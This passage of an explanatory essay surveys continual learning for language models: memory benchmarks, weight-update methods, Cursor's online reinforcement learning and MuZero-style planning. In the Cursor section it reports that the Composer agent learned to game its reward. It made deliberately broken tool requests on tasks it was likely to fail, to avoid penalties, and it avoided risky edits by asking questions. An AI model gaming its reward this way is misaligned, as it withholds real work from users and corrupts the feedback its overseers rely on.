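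*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, which introduces a test called ImprintBench, separates memorising a new fact from several harder abilities, such as correcting an outdated belief, combining the new fact with older knowledge, and bringing it up when a question only hints at it. A system could store every fact it meets and still lack all of these abilities.

Persistent memory could even make an agent worse, because an instruction that helps with one kind of task can do damage when the agent applies it to another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found this in a series of code-repair tasks, reported in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*. They saved each tested skill under the family of tasks it came from and let the agent retrieve it only for that family. With everything else held fixed, this raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further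 comparisons with tasks in random order, memory sorted by task family beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The agent with the shared memory therefore did about 0.008 worse than the agent that saved nothing new.

### Continual Learning Bench

To test whether memory helps an agent, researchers need tasks where experience improves performance but general knowledge does not. Asawa and colleagues built six such tasks, with 301 problems in total, for a benchmark they published in June 2026. The problems within each task share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working on them. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience ought to help.

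| Task | Problems | What an agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | The layout of the tables and quirks such as prices in cents |
| Software repair | 19 | Where the main code and tests are in two projects |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones |
| Disease studies | 20 | What predicts survival across five differently organised studies |
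| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | How demand grows for different products and cities |

A high score on these tasks could still come from a strong model that learned nothing along the way. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it starts afresh every time. The difference is the gain. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the gain by the room for improvement that the system had:

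normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1.0, it has gained 0.15 of its 0.60 headroom, a normalised gain of 25%. A stronger model that scores 0.80 without experience and 0.82 with it would have a higher score but a normalised gain of only 10%.

The highest normalised gain in the first results was 25.4% of the available improvement, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. Several specialised memory systems did worse, including some that cost more to run. Snorkel AI helped build the test, and its leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, gives somewhat different averages for the same systems. The table below compares different kinds of memory for the same model. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that apply compaction, and ACE keeps a "playbook"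 of lessons that it updates after each problem.

| Model | Memory | Normalised gain, Asawa and colleagues | Normalised gain, Snorkel AI | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes file | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
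| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes file | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. This holds for most of the table, but Mem0 is an exception. It tied with full history in the paper and leads on the leaderboard, and each of the two had the larger gain on three of the six tasks. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 percentage points either way for GPT-5.4 with its full history. GPT-5.4's gain with a notes file is twice as large on the leaderboard as in the paper, so small differences in rank probably mean very little. A safer conclusion is that no dedicated memory system has clearly beaten the simplest method.

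The comparison also favours the simplest method, full history, which works best when the history fits in the context window. These tasks contain between 12 and 120 problems, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can last much longer. An agent that had worked on one company's software for a year could not fit its full history in the window, and the methods might then rank quite differently.

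Stronger or more expensive models did not reliably learn more. With full history, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model, gained 16.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%. If these differences hold up, the ability to use experience is at least partly separate from the abilities that ordinary tests measure.

Memory sometimes hurt performance. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) at poker when it treated each hand as new, but 115 when it had a notes file. Each opponent had fixed habits, so experience should have helped, but the opponents changed several times during the task. Notes on one opponent may have led the model to misplay against the next, though we can't confirm that from the totals alone.

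Asawa and colleagues describe two failures that show how a system can have the right information and still not benefit from it. In the sales task, an agent saw a good score of 0.945 and concluded that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it cut its forecast to about 228 sales a year for the next five years. When the score slipped to 0.936, the agent decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth from 321 sales to 580. It had let two nearly identical results outweigh everything it had seen about long-term demand.

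The other failure comes from the disease task, where an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study lacked the variables that defined 28 of those groups, but earlier studies had included them, and the agent's notes contained relevant material. The agent decided that the groups belonged to some other study, gave all 28 the same figures, and earned almost nothing. A larger memory would not have helped, because the agent failed to recognise that the old information applied.

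*SCLATE* (2026) reports more favourable results for memory in general. It tested two harnesses with several memory systems and ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every version with memory beat the version without it. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. On a test of recall across sessions, Claude Code's built-in memory scored 85 and 91 with two models, while the built-in memory of Hermes, the other harness, scored 66 and 51 with the same two. A poor result may therefore reflect the software around a model more than the model itself.

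### A board game that rewards practice

Continual Learning Bench is broad, but it allows only limited practice at any one thing. EBR-bench, which the research organisation Epoch AI launched in July 2026, has systems repeatedly play one difficult board game, Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness, builds a deck of cards and pursues objectives. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it demands little spatial reasoning, so weak vision should not hold them back. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the section used in the test.

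A system normally plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two. It has to discover the objectives itself. The harness compacts the history when it reaches a set length, usually 250,000 tokens, and the system can write notes to preserve specific information across compactions.

To measure learning, Epoch AI also runs each model with only two playthroughs and tells it to do its best from the start. The learning score is the number of objectives the model reaches after practice minus the number it reaches without it, so a model that reaches 12 with practice and 10 without scores 2. Unlike the normalised gain in Continual Learning Bench, this score isn't adjusted for how much room the model has to improve, so a model that reached 19 objectives without practice could never score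 above 2.

Epoch AI recruited 15 people for comparison, and 13 stayed long enough to be included. They played through a text interface with nearly the same information as the AI systems, for $30 an hour plus bonuses for good scores. The best of them completed all 21 objectives. Epoch AI could not erase people's memory of the game between attempts, so it measured their learning as the difference between their first two playthroughs and their scored ones. This may exaggerate human learning a little, because people knew their early attempts would not count.

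Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the launch report, found little evidence that models learn from experience. When outside auditors reviewed the test at the end of July, learning scores were still negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing 5 more objectives in one experimental setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models had learning scores between 2 and 3.

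That is a large change in about three months, and the agents' basic method of remembering, compaction and a folder of notes, stayed the same. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better note-taking by more capable models. If that is right, an observer waiting for a new memory component would have missed the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI changed the instructions in August to make it clearer that agents had to find the objectives themselves, and because the figure of 5 comes from a single setting.

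Keeping more history in this game helped one leading model and hurt another. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly 3 objectives, when the harness compacted its history at 250,000 tokens instead of at a much higher limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction. These opposite results on the same task make it hard to say in general whether full history works better than summaries.

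#### The card that GPT-6 Astra exploited

The overall score rose suddenly in September with GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports, Astra completed every objective in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let players avoid much of the game's usual planning around travel and fatigue. Earlier models had used the card but not to its full effect.

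Epoch AI accepted that the tactic was legitimate, and the best human player had also used it. Epoch AI still banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick. In tests on several other leading models, the ban made no significant difference to their scores.

Astra might have worked out the trick over several playthroughs, which would be an impressive case of learning from experience. Or it might have seen the possibility as soon as it read the card, in which case practice contributed nothing. A perfect score is consistent with both explanations, but a run with only two playthroughs would help to distinguish them.

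#### The audit

Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to check the test, reviewed it in July. The auditors thought the game was very well constructed but were less satisfied with it as a test of learning. The agents could learn only through summaries and notes, and the setup made both harder to use well. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected. The auditors suggested turning off notes or compaction to measure their effect, making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them more practice.

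Epoch AI responded to the first suggestion with its two-playthrough comparison. The comparison is only a partial answer, because agents in the short runs can still take notes and the harness still compacts their history. Epoch AI declined to force agents to tidy their notes or to warn them about compaction, because managing without such help is part of the ability it wants to measure. It had tried 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but stopped because the extra practice cost a lot and had little effect.

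Both sides have a point, and they seem to want different tests. A setup with more help would show how much today's models can learn under good conditions. Epoch AI's setup is closer to what a customer gets from an ordinary product, and Epoch AI agrees that it probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn. A high learning score in this test is therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn than a low score is that it can't.

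### How a real advance would show

If a newly announced kind of memory is a real advance, the same model should gain more from experience with it than with the old memory. Its final score should rise too, because gain alone can mislead. On the disease task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notes file had the lowest final score of any system but also the largest gain, because it had done so badly without experience that it had plenty of room to improve.

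It would also help to measure performance when conditions change, such as when a new poker opponent arrives or a database is reorganised. Asawa and colleagues separate the gain on the first problem after a change, before any new feedback, from the gain on later problems, when feedback is available. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on the first problem. It could adapt to new conditions once it had seen them, but it carried over very little from earlier ones. A memory that held general lessons as well as recent details should help on that first problem.

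The order of the tasks can make a memory system look better than it is. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues) uses coding, online research and language reasoning tasks to compare sequences designed so that earlier solutions help later with ordinary sequences that lack this guarantee. The specially built sequences separated good memory designs from weak ones much more clearly. In ordinary sequences, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made performance worse. Continual Learning Bench also guarantees that experience is useful, because the problems in each task share a hidden structure. A system could therefore do very well there and still gain little in a normal week's work, where much of what it did one day is irrelevant the next. A major advance should improve performance in both kinds of sequence, or at least not reduce it in the ordinary kind.

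Improvement should also continue for longer. People can take dozens of playthroughs to master Earthborne Rangers. If agents improve little after ten, they are probably not building much on what they have already learned, unless they are close to the maximum score. If a system did clearly better on its eighteenth attempt than on its tenth, with the card still banned and objectives still left to find, that would go beyond what Epoch AI had seen when it dropped the longer runs.

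In the database and software tasks, an agent earns more by reaching a correct answer in fewer steps, so part of its gain can come from doing familiar work faster rather than from solving harder problems. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) separates these effects in a sequence of machine-learning research tasks by measuring how experience from earlier tasks changes an agent's starting point, how it explores, and its final solution. A memory that improved only the starting point could still be very valuable to a business, but a capability jump would also require sharply better final solutions.

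## Online learning while a system is in use

Online learning updates a model's weights from its experience, whereas the memory systems described so far store that experience outside the weights. A correction on Monday can therefore change how the model works on Tuesday without the model having to look up a note. Patel's predicted jump depends on systems learning on the job in this way, and at least one company already does this in a limited form.

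### Why changing the weights is hard

The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so an adjustment that helps with a new task can ruin its performance on an old one. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may forget even more.

An imaginary network with only two weights, u and v, shows the problem. Both start at 2. The old task needs u to be 2 and doesn't use v, while the new task needs u + v to equal 7. Training on the new task raises both weights equally, because they contribute equally to the error, and stops when each reaches 3.5. The network can now do the new task, but u is wrong for the old one. Setting u to 2 and v to 5 would have satisfied both tasks, but training measured only the error on the new task, so nothing kept u at 2.

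A network can also gradually lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. After long training on changing tasks, some of its units produce the same output whatever the input, and some weights grow so large that normal adjustments barely affect them.

Feedback from real use is also harder to learn from than pre-training data, where the correct next word is always available. A user who accepts an answer may not have checked it, and one who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. Even a clear complaint rarely shows which of an agent's hundred steps went wrong, so a developer has to combine feedback from many interactions before changing anything.

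Models whose weights change during use are also expensive to run. If 1,000 customers each had their own retrained copy of Llama 3 70B, the copies would take up 140 terabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for one shared copy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra storage by freezing the main weights and training a small add-on for each customer. Transformer compares an add-on's size to that of a short phone video, but says add-ons can't handle large changes in skill.

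Developers usually test a model before release and assume that it won't change afterwards. According to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, many methods for evaluating models and keeping their behaviour acceptable rely on that assumption. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in *Transformer*, warns that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning.

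### Protecting old skills

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the training for a new one. In the two-weight network, training on both errors together leads to u = 2 and v = 5. Replay works on large models, and *Transformer* lists it among the workarounds AI companies rely on.

Rehearsing earlier tasks takes more training as a system learns more of them. Suppose a system learns 100 tasks in a row, and each takes one unit of training. If it rehearsed every earlier task in full whenever it learned a new one, the total would be 5,050 units instead of 100. Rehearsing a tenth of each earlier task would reduce the total to 595, but a tenth might not be enough to prevent forgetting. The developer also has to keep the old examples, and customers may not allow that if the examples come from their private conversations.

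Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, works without the old examples. It adds a penalty for changing weights that the old task depended on:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

- L(θ) is the total that training tries to reduce, and θ stands for all the weights.
- L_new(θ) is the error on the new task. Ordinary training would use only this term.
- θᵢ − θ*ᵢ is the distance that weight number i has moved from its value at the end of the old task. Squaring it makes large moves much more costly than small ones.
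- Fᵢ is the importance of that weight to the old task. Researchers estimate it from how strongly small changes in the weight affect the network's answers.
- λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. At zero the network learns as usual, and at a very high value its important weights hardly move.
- Σᵢ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

In the two-weight network, F is positive for u and zero for v. Training therefore leaves u at 2 and moves v to 5.

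As a real network learns more tasks, more of its weights become important and fewer are free to change. The formula also treats each weight separately, although a change in one can sometimes compensate for a change in another. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on small networks that classified handwritten digits or played Atari games.

### Keeping the ability to learn

Continual backpropagation deals with loss of plasticity. Backpropagation is the standard way of working out how to adjust each weight. The continual version also keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is, and regularly gives fresh random weights to the least useful units, a tiny fraction of the total, so the network always has some units that can still learn easily.

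Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues published the main tests in *Nature* in 2024. Over a long series of simple image-recognition tasks, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline, but the networks tested were tiny compared with modern language models.

Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, goes further in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. Resetting the least useful units probably protects the most useful ones to some extent. But a network that learns its 2,000th task easily may still have forgotten its first, and nobody has published a study that tested his claim on a large language model.

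### A model as its own teacher

Another approach limits forgetting by keeping each change to the model's weights small. When developers fine-tune a model on expert answers, they usually train it to copy text it would not have written itself, which can change its weights a lot. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the model as its own teacher.

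The model first receives a question together with an expert's answer to it. In this role it is the teacher. The same model then receives the question alone, as the student, and writes its own answer. At each token, the algorithm compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to the possible next tokens, and adjusts the student's weights to bring it closer to the teacher. The quantity to reduce is

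average, over the student's answers y, of log [P(y | question) / P(y | question, expert answer)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Suppose the student gives some answer a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The ratio is 4, its logarithm is positive, and training makes that answer less likely. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from the mirror image of this formula, which weights the comparison by the teacher's probabilities.)

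On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems alone and 100% as the teacher, which isn't surprising because the teacher had seen the expert's answer. The more useful result is that the teacher's behaviour differed from the original model's about half as much as the behaviour of a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way did (0.68 against 1.26 on a standard measure of difference).

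Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three skills in a row: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. It kept the earlier skills while learning the later ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost ground on each skill as soon as training moved to the next. They also taught a model about natural disasters from 2025, which it could not have known about:

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
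|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Fixed weights, with the right article supplied | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. Self-distillation did far better than ordinary fine-tuning on such questions, so the model had apparently absorbed the facts instead of memorising set answers. The bottom row weakens the case for changing weights at all, since a model with fixed weights did slightly better when given the article to read. But Shenfeld and colleagues always gave that model the correct article, and a real retrieval system sometimes picks the wrong one.

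The method depends on how well a model learns from its context, which improves with size. On the science questions, self-distillation scored below ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, 4 points above it with 7 billion, and 7 points above it with 14 billion. If the trend continues, the largest models would benefit most, but Shenfeld and colleagues tested no models close to that size. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The student still forgot some of what it had learned before, and it occasionally began an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text.

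A follow-up, *iSDFT* (2026), points out that the original method treats the teacher as the complete solution at every step, which favours learning new things over retaining old ones, and makes the teacher's influence adjustable. Both versions learn from demonstrations prepared in advance, so these are laboratory tests of continual learning. In real use, the system would also have to find something worth learning from.

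### Parts that change at different speeds

Two designs from Google build weight changes into the architecture. *Titans* (2025) combines a core that processes only recent text with a memory module, a small network whose weights change as the model reads. The module learns to recall each token's value from its key. Its error for a key k and value v is ‖M(k) − v‖², the squared distance between the recalled value M(k) and the actual value v. A large error means the input was surprising, and the module's weights change more. An unusual clause in a contract would therefore change them more than the twentieth repetition of a standard phrase.

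Outsiders had trouble checking the results. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the design, reports that the original came without code and left several choices unclear.

It is also doubtful whether such a module provides lasting learning. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops a similar memory, says that typically no skill carries over to an unrelated context once the memory is cleared. The weights change during use, but the result is more like a compressed context window than the experience an employee gains on the job.

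Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, aim for something more durable. They describe a transformer as a system with two extreme speeds, because its handling of the context changes with every token while its stored knowledge never changes after training. Their model, Hope, adds speeds in between. It contains a chain of blocks, and each block collects corrections over a fixed number of tokens, C, before it applies them:

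new weights = old weights − sum of the corrections from the last C tokens

If three blocks had C values of 500, 5,000 and 50,000, a text of 100,000 tokens would change them 200, 20 and 2 times, respectively. When a fast block loses information, a slower one may still hold it, and the design lets the fast block recover it.

Behrouz and colleagues trained versions of Hope with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger one averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer of the same size. The different speeds account for only a little of this, since removing the chain of blocks lowered the reasoning score from 58.1% to 57.3%. Transformers were still better at finding details in a text, scoring 67.3% against 41.9% on one test.

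The researchers tested forgetting in a separate experiment, using adapted versions of Llama 3 with up to 8 billion weights. The models started with little ability in Manchu or Kalamang. They read material on one language and then the other, before translating from both. An ordinary model lost most of what it had gained from the material. Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as when it learned each language alone. Hope also did better than elastic weight consolidation at sorting short texts, such as bank customers' questions, into categories introduced in stages.

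Learning two languages is a very short test of whether a model can keep learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably just making a model "forget a little bit less". He added that people still choose and package the data, whereas a model that learned as people do would have to collect its own data and work out what problem it was solving. Ali Behrouz also doubted that his own results were enough.

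### Why pooled learning might bring a jump

If a company solved these problems, Patel expects that its AI system would pool what its copies learn, whereas an employee who learns to handle a difficult supplier has colleagues who must be taught separately. If 100,000 copies each worked for a month, the shared model would have more than 8,000 years of experience to draw on.

Patel returned to the argument in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. AI companies currently train models on tasks that can be repeated thousands of times in identical conditions, such as adding a feature to a copy of a program. Nobody can rerun a court case or the founding of a business like that, and the outcome may take months. A system would have to learn such work from a few real attempts. Patel points out that deployed models are exposed to exactly this kind of work, but that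 the companies don't use it to improve them, even though serving users takes up 30% to 50% of a company's computation.

The figure of 8,000 years overstates how much the copies would learn, since thousands of copies doing similar work would mostly learn the same lessons. Pooling those lessons is also a separate technical problem. In the two-weight network, one copy might raise u to suit its customer while another lowered it, and the average would suit neither. Some customers would also refuse to let a supplier train on confidential work. Pooling even a small fraction of the experience could still be very powerful, but solving forgetting would not automatically make pooling work.

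Patel did not expect it soon. In June 2025 he put even odds on AI learning white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which he thinks would be pointless if a human-like learner were close. If the companies suddenly stopped buying such environments, that might be an early sign to outsiders that such a learner is near.

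### Whether a long context could do the same job

Nathan Lambert replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks that current systems already amount to AGI, and that the kind of learning Patel describes doesn't matter for the path they are on. He expects somebody to solve it eventually, but with a new type of AI. So the two disagree mainly about whether today's models will stall without online learning, and less about whether it would be a major change.

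People who think today's models can manage without online learning often point to longer context windows. If an employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its window. At the earlier rate of a million tokens a day, that is about 125 million tokens, some 60 times the largest common windows. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, and at that pace windows would be long enough in a little over a year. That pace may not last, since the largest common windows in January 2026 were still two million tokens, the same as the older Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google.

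Keeping 125 million tokens in context would also take a lot of memory. A single user would need about 41 terabytes with Llama 3 70B's design, or about 9 terabytes with DeepSeek-V3's, which compresses the stored data.

A deeper objection is that some learning may not fit in a context of any size. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model with fixed weights can only choose among the ideas its weights can represent, and that a truly new field lies far outside them. Patel adds that squeezing experience into weights forces a system to find general patterns, whereas keeping a perfect record does not. Neither argument includes a measurement of how much ordinary work needs such new ideas. A long context may well be enough for learning a firm's filing system or an editor's taste.

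The two routes also help each other. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes current models as having two superhuman memories, one in the weights and one in the context, with no path between them. Self-distillation is an attempt to create one. It works better when a model learns well from its context, so progress on long contexts could make weight changes both easier and less necessary.

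### Learning only from experience

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human examples. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only roughly approximate it and must constantly update that approximation. A simulated office, for example, can't include the software that a real office will buy next year. Because of this hypothesis, they call synthetic data, which developers generate by computer, "a big mistake".

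Sequoia Capital also reports that Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that the founders want to build a trillion-weight system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't show that an agent should begin without human knowledge. A language model could start with what people have written and update that knowledge as the world changes, which is closer to Patel's idea. If Sutton is right, though, the architectural sign may first appear in an agent that can't yet hold a conversation, and anyone watching only chatbots would miss it.

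### Online learning in a released product

The programming tool Cursor has used a form of online learning since at least September 2025. Its Tab model suggests the next change to the code as a programmer types. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company retrains the model on users' responses to these suggestions. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely.

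In a simplified version of the scheme, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. It handles over 400 million requests a day. The company releases an updated model, collects responses to it and has data ready for the next step within 1.5 to 2 hours.

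The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model had made 100 suggestions and users had accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49. On these figures, the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which helps programmers but doesn't add much to what the model can do.

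By March 2026 Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, an agent for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each update uses billions of tokens from user interactions and takes about five hours, including tests to catch any loss of ability. In a comparison with the previous version, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

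Composer also learned some bad habits from the noisy feedback. Cursor discarded examples in which the agent used a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to avoid penalties by making broken tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. With less supervision, either problem could have reached every user within hours.

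Cursor's experience partly contradicts Patel's complaint that companies waste the data from their models' use. It also suggests why learning more from that data might not bring a jump. The reward measures whether programmers like an edit, so the model gets no signal about anything outside programming. Each improvement of a few per cent takes an enormous amount of data. The company also still needs invented tasks, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a later version trained on 25 times as many of them as its predecessor.

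The same version seems to use a form of self-distillation. The website Random Chaos reports that when the agent goes wrong during training, Cursor inserts a corrective hint into its context, then trains the model to act the same way without the hint. Unlike a rejected edit, a written hint can explain what went wrong, so this method might eventually reduce the number of examples needed.

### The forecast for 2026

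Some people at Anthropic have been more optimistic than Patel. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which quotes both, also reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the field is three to five big papers away from a solution.

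With less than three months of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks unlikely to come true if it refers to lasting changes in the weights. In June, Patel was still describing the experience of deployed models as wasted, and no developer has since publicly shown a general model that keeps learning from its users in this way, though a company could have one in private. The word "satisfying" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 now improves with practice at Epoch AI's board game by taking notes, and if better notes count, the forecast has partly come true.

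Preventing forgetting entirely might matter less than it sounds. The May 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field spent years on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Liu objects to Hope on similar grounds, since a model that never forgot anything would still need to work out what was worth learning.

### Telling a narrow case from the predicted sign

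Patel predicts a system that would learn many kinds of work, keep what it had learned, need few examples, and share its gains across copies. Existing cases have only some of these properties.

| Case | Breadth | Retention | Examples needed | Sharing across copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Tab model | Code suggestions | Not reported | A very large number of user responses | Yes, all users get the update |
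| Composer | Programming | Cursor tests for losses | Billions of tokens per update | Yes |
| Self-distillation | Three skills in a row | Good, with some loss | A prepared set for each skill | Not tested |
| Titans | Long texts | Lost when the memory is cleared | One reading | No |
| Hope | Two languages in a row | Good in this test | One reading | Not tested |

Sharing is the easiest property to achieve, because a company can send everyone the same new weights. Cursor has done this for a year without any general jump in ability, so another product that retrains on its users' clicks should barely change a forecast. Learning broadly from a few examples is harder. Engram, a start-up whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model can use what a long-serving employee would know about the company.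 That could give it some breadth, but if each customer's model stayed private, what it learned would not be shared with other customers.

A developer who claimed to have all four could support the claim with a fairly simple trial. The system would spend a few weeks on an unfamiliar job, with only the corrections a new employee would get. The testers would then delete its notes and history, so that any remaining gain had to come from the weights. They would test it on both the new job and its old ones, then give the new job to a copy that had been working somewhere else.

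## Planning modules and world models

Planning means predicting the outcomes of several possible actions and comparing them before taking one. For example, a driver who sees a traffic jam ahead is planning if they work out whether a side street would be quicker, but not if they take the usual road out of habit. A world model makes the predictions, and a planning module uses them to choose an action.

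The experts Cremer interviewed disagreed about whether planning would emerge from training or need new ideas. Since then, researchers have built planners into game-playing programs and robots, while language models have learned to solve planning puzzles without a built-in planner.

### How MuZero chooses a move

The clearest example of a built-in planner is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, also looked ahead, but it used the exact rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced those rules with a world model that the program learns for itself. To play one move in Go, it goes through four steps:

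1. Encode. A network turns the last eight board positions into a block of numbers, the hidden state. Nobody needs to be able to redraw the board from these numbers, which only have to hold what helps in choosing a move.
2. Predict. One network estimates from the hidden state which moves look worth playing and who will win. Another takes the hidden state and an imagined move and produces the next hidden state.
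3. Search. The program builds a tree of imagined positions, 800 times adding one new position at the end of a promising line. Each time, it estimates who would win from there and updates the average result of every move along that line.
4. Choose. The program picks a move with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it. After the opponent's reply, it starts again.

During the search, MuZero has to divide its 800 tries between moves that have gone well so far and moves it has hardly looked at. At each imagined position it follows the move with the highest score:

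score = Q + P × c × √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's first impression of the move, as a probability. N is the number of times the search has tried this move, and N_total is the number of tries for all moves from this position. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly as the search continues. Here is an invented example after 100 tries:

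| Move | Average result (Q) | First impression (P) | Tries (N) | Bonus for being untried | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 70 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 29 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The search tries C next, although C has the worst record, because one try is very little evidence. If the second try also goes badly and C's average drops to 0.35, its score falls to about 0.56 and the search returns to A.

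During training, the program also adjusts the network's initial move predictions towards the results of the search, so the next search starts from better predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games without using the rules in its search, and it beat the previous best Atari program in 42 of 57 games.

### Why the success stayed in games

A planner that doesn't need to be given the rules ought to suit many kinds of work, and Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped their method would lead to applications in the real world, where perfect simulators don't exist. But MuZero had several advantages in games that it would lack in most work.

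One was practice that was easy to repeat and had a clear score. The Atari version learned from 20 billion frames of play, roughly ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Nobody can launch a product a million times to find the best approach, and the people involved may disagree afterwards about whether a launch went well.

Games also have short lists of moves. A Go board has 361 points and the Atari controls allow 18 actions, whereas a language model selects each token from about 100,000 options. That makes about 10²⁵ possible continuations of just five tokens. A program could search over whole ideas instead, but then someone has to decide what counts as one move.

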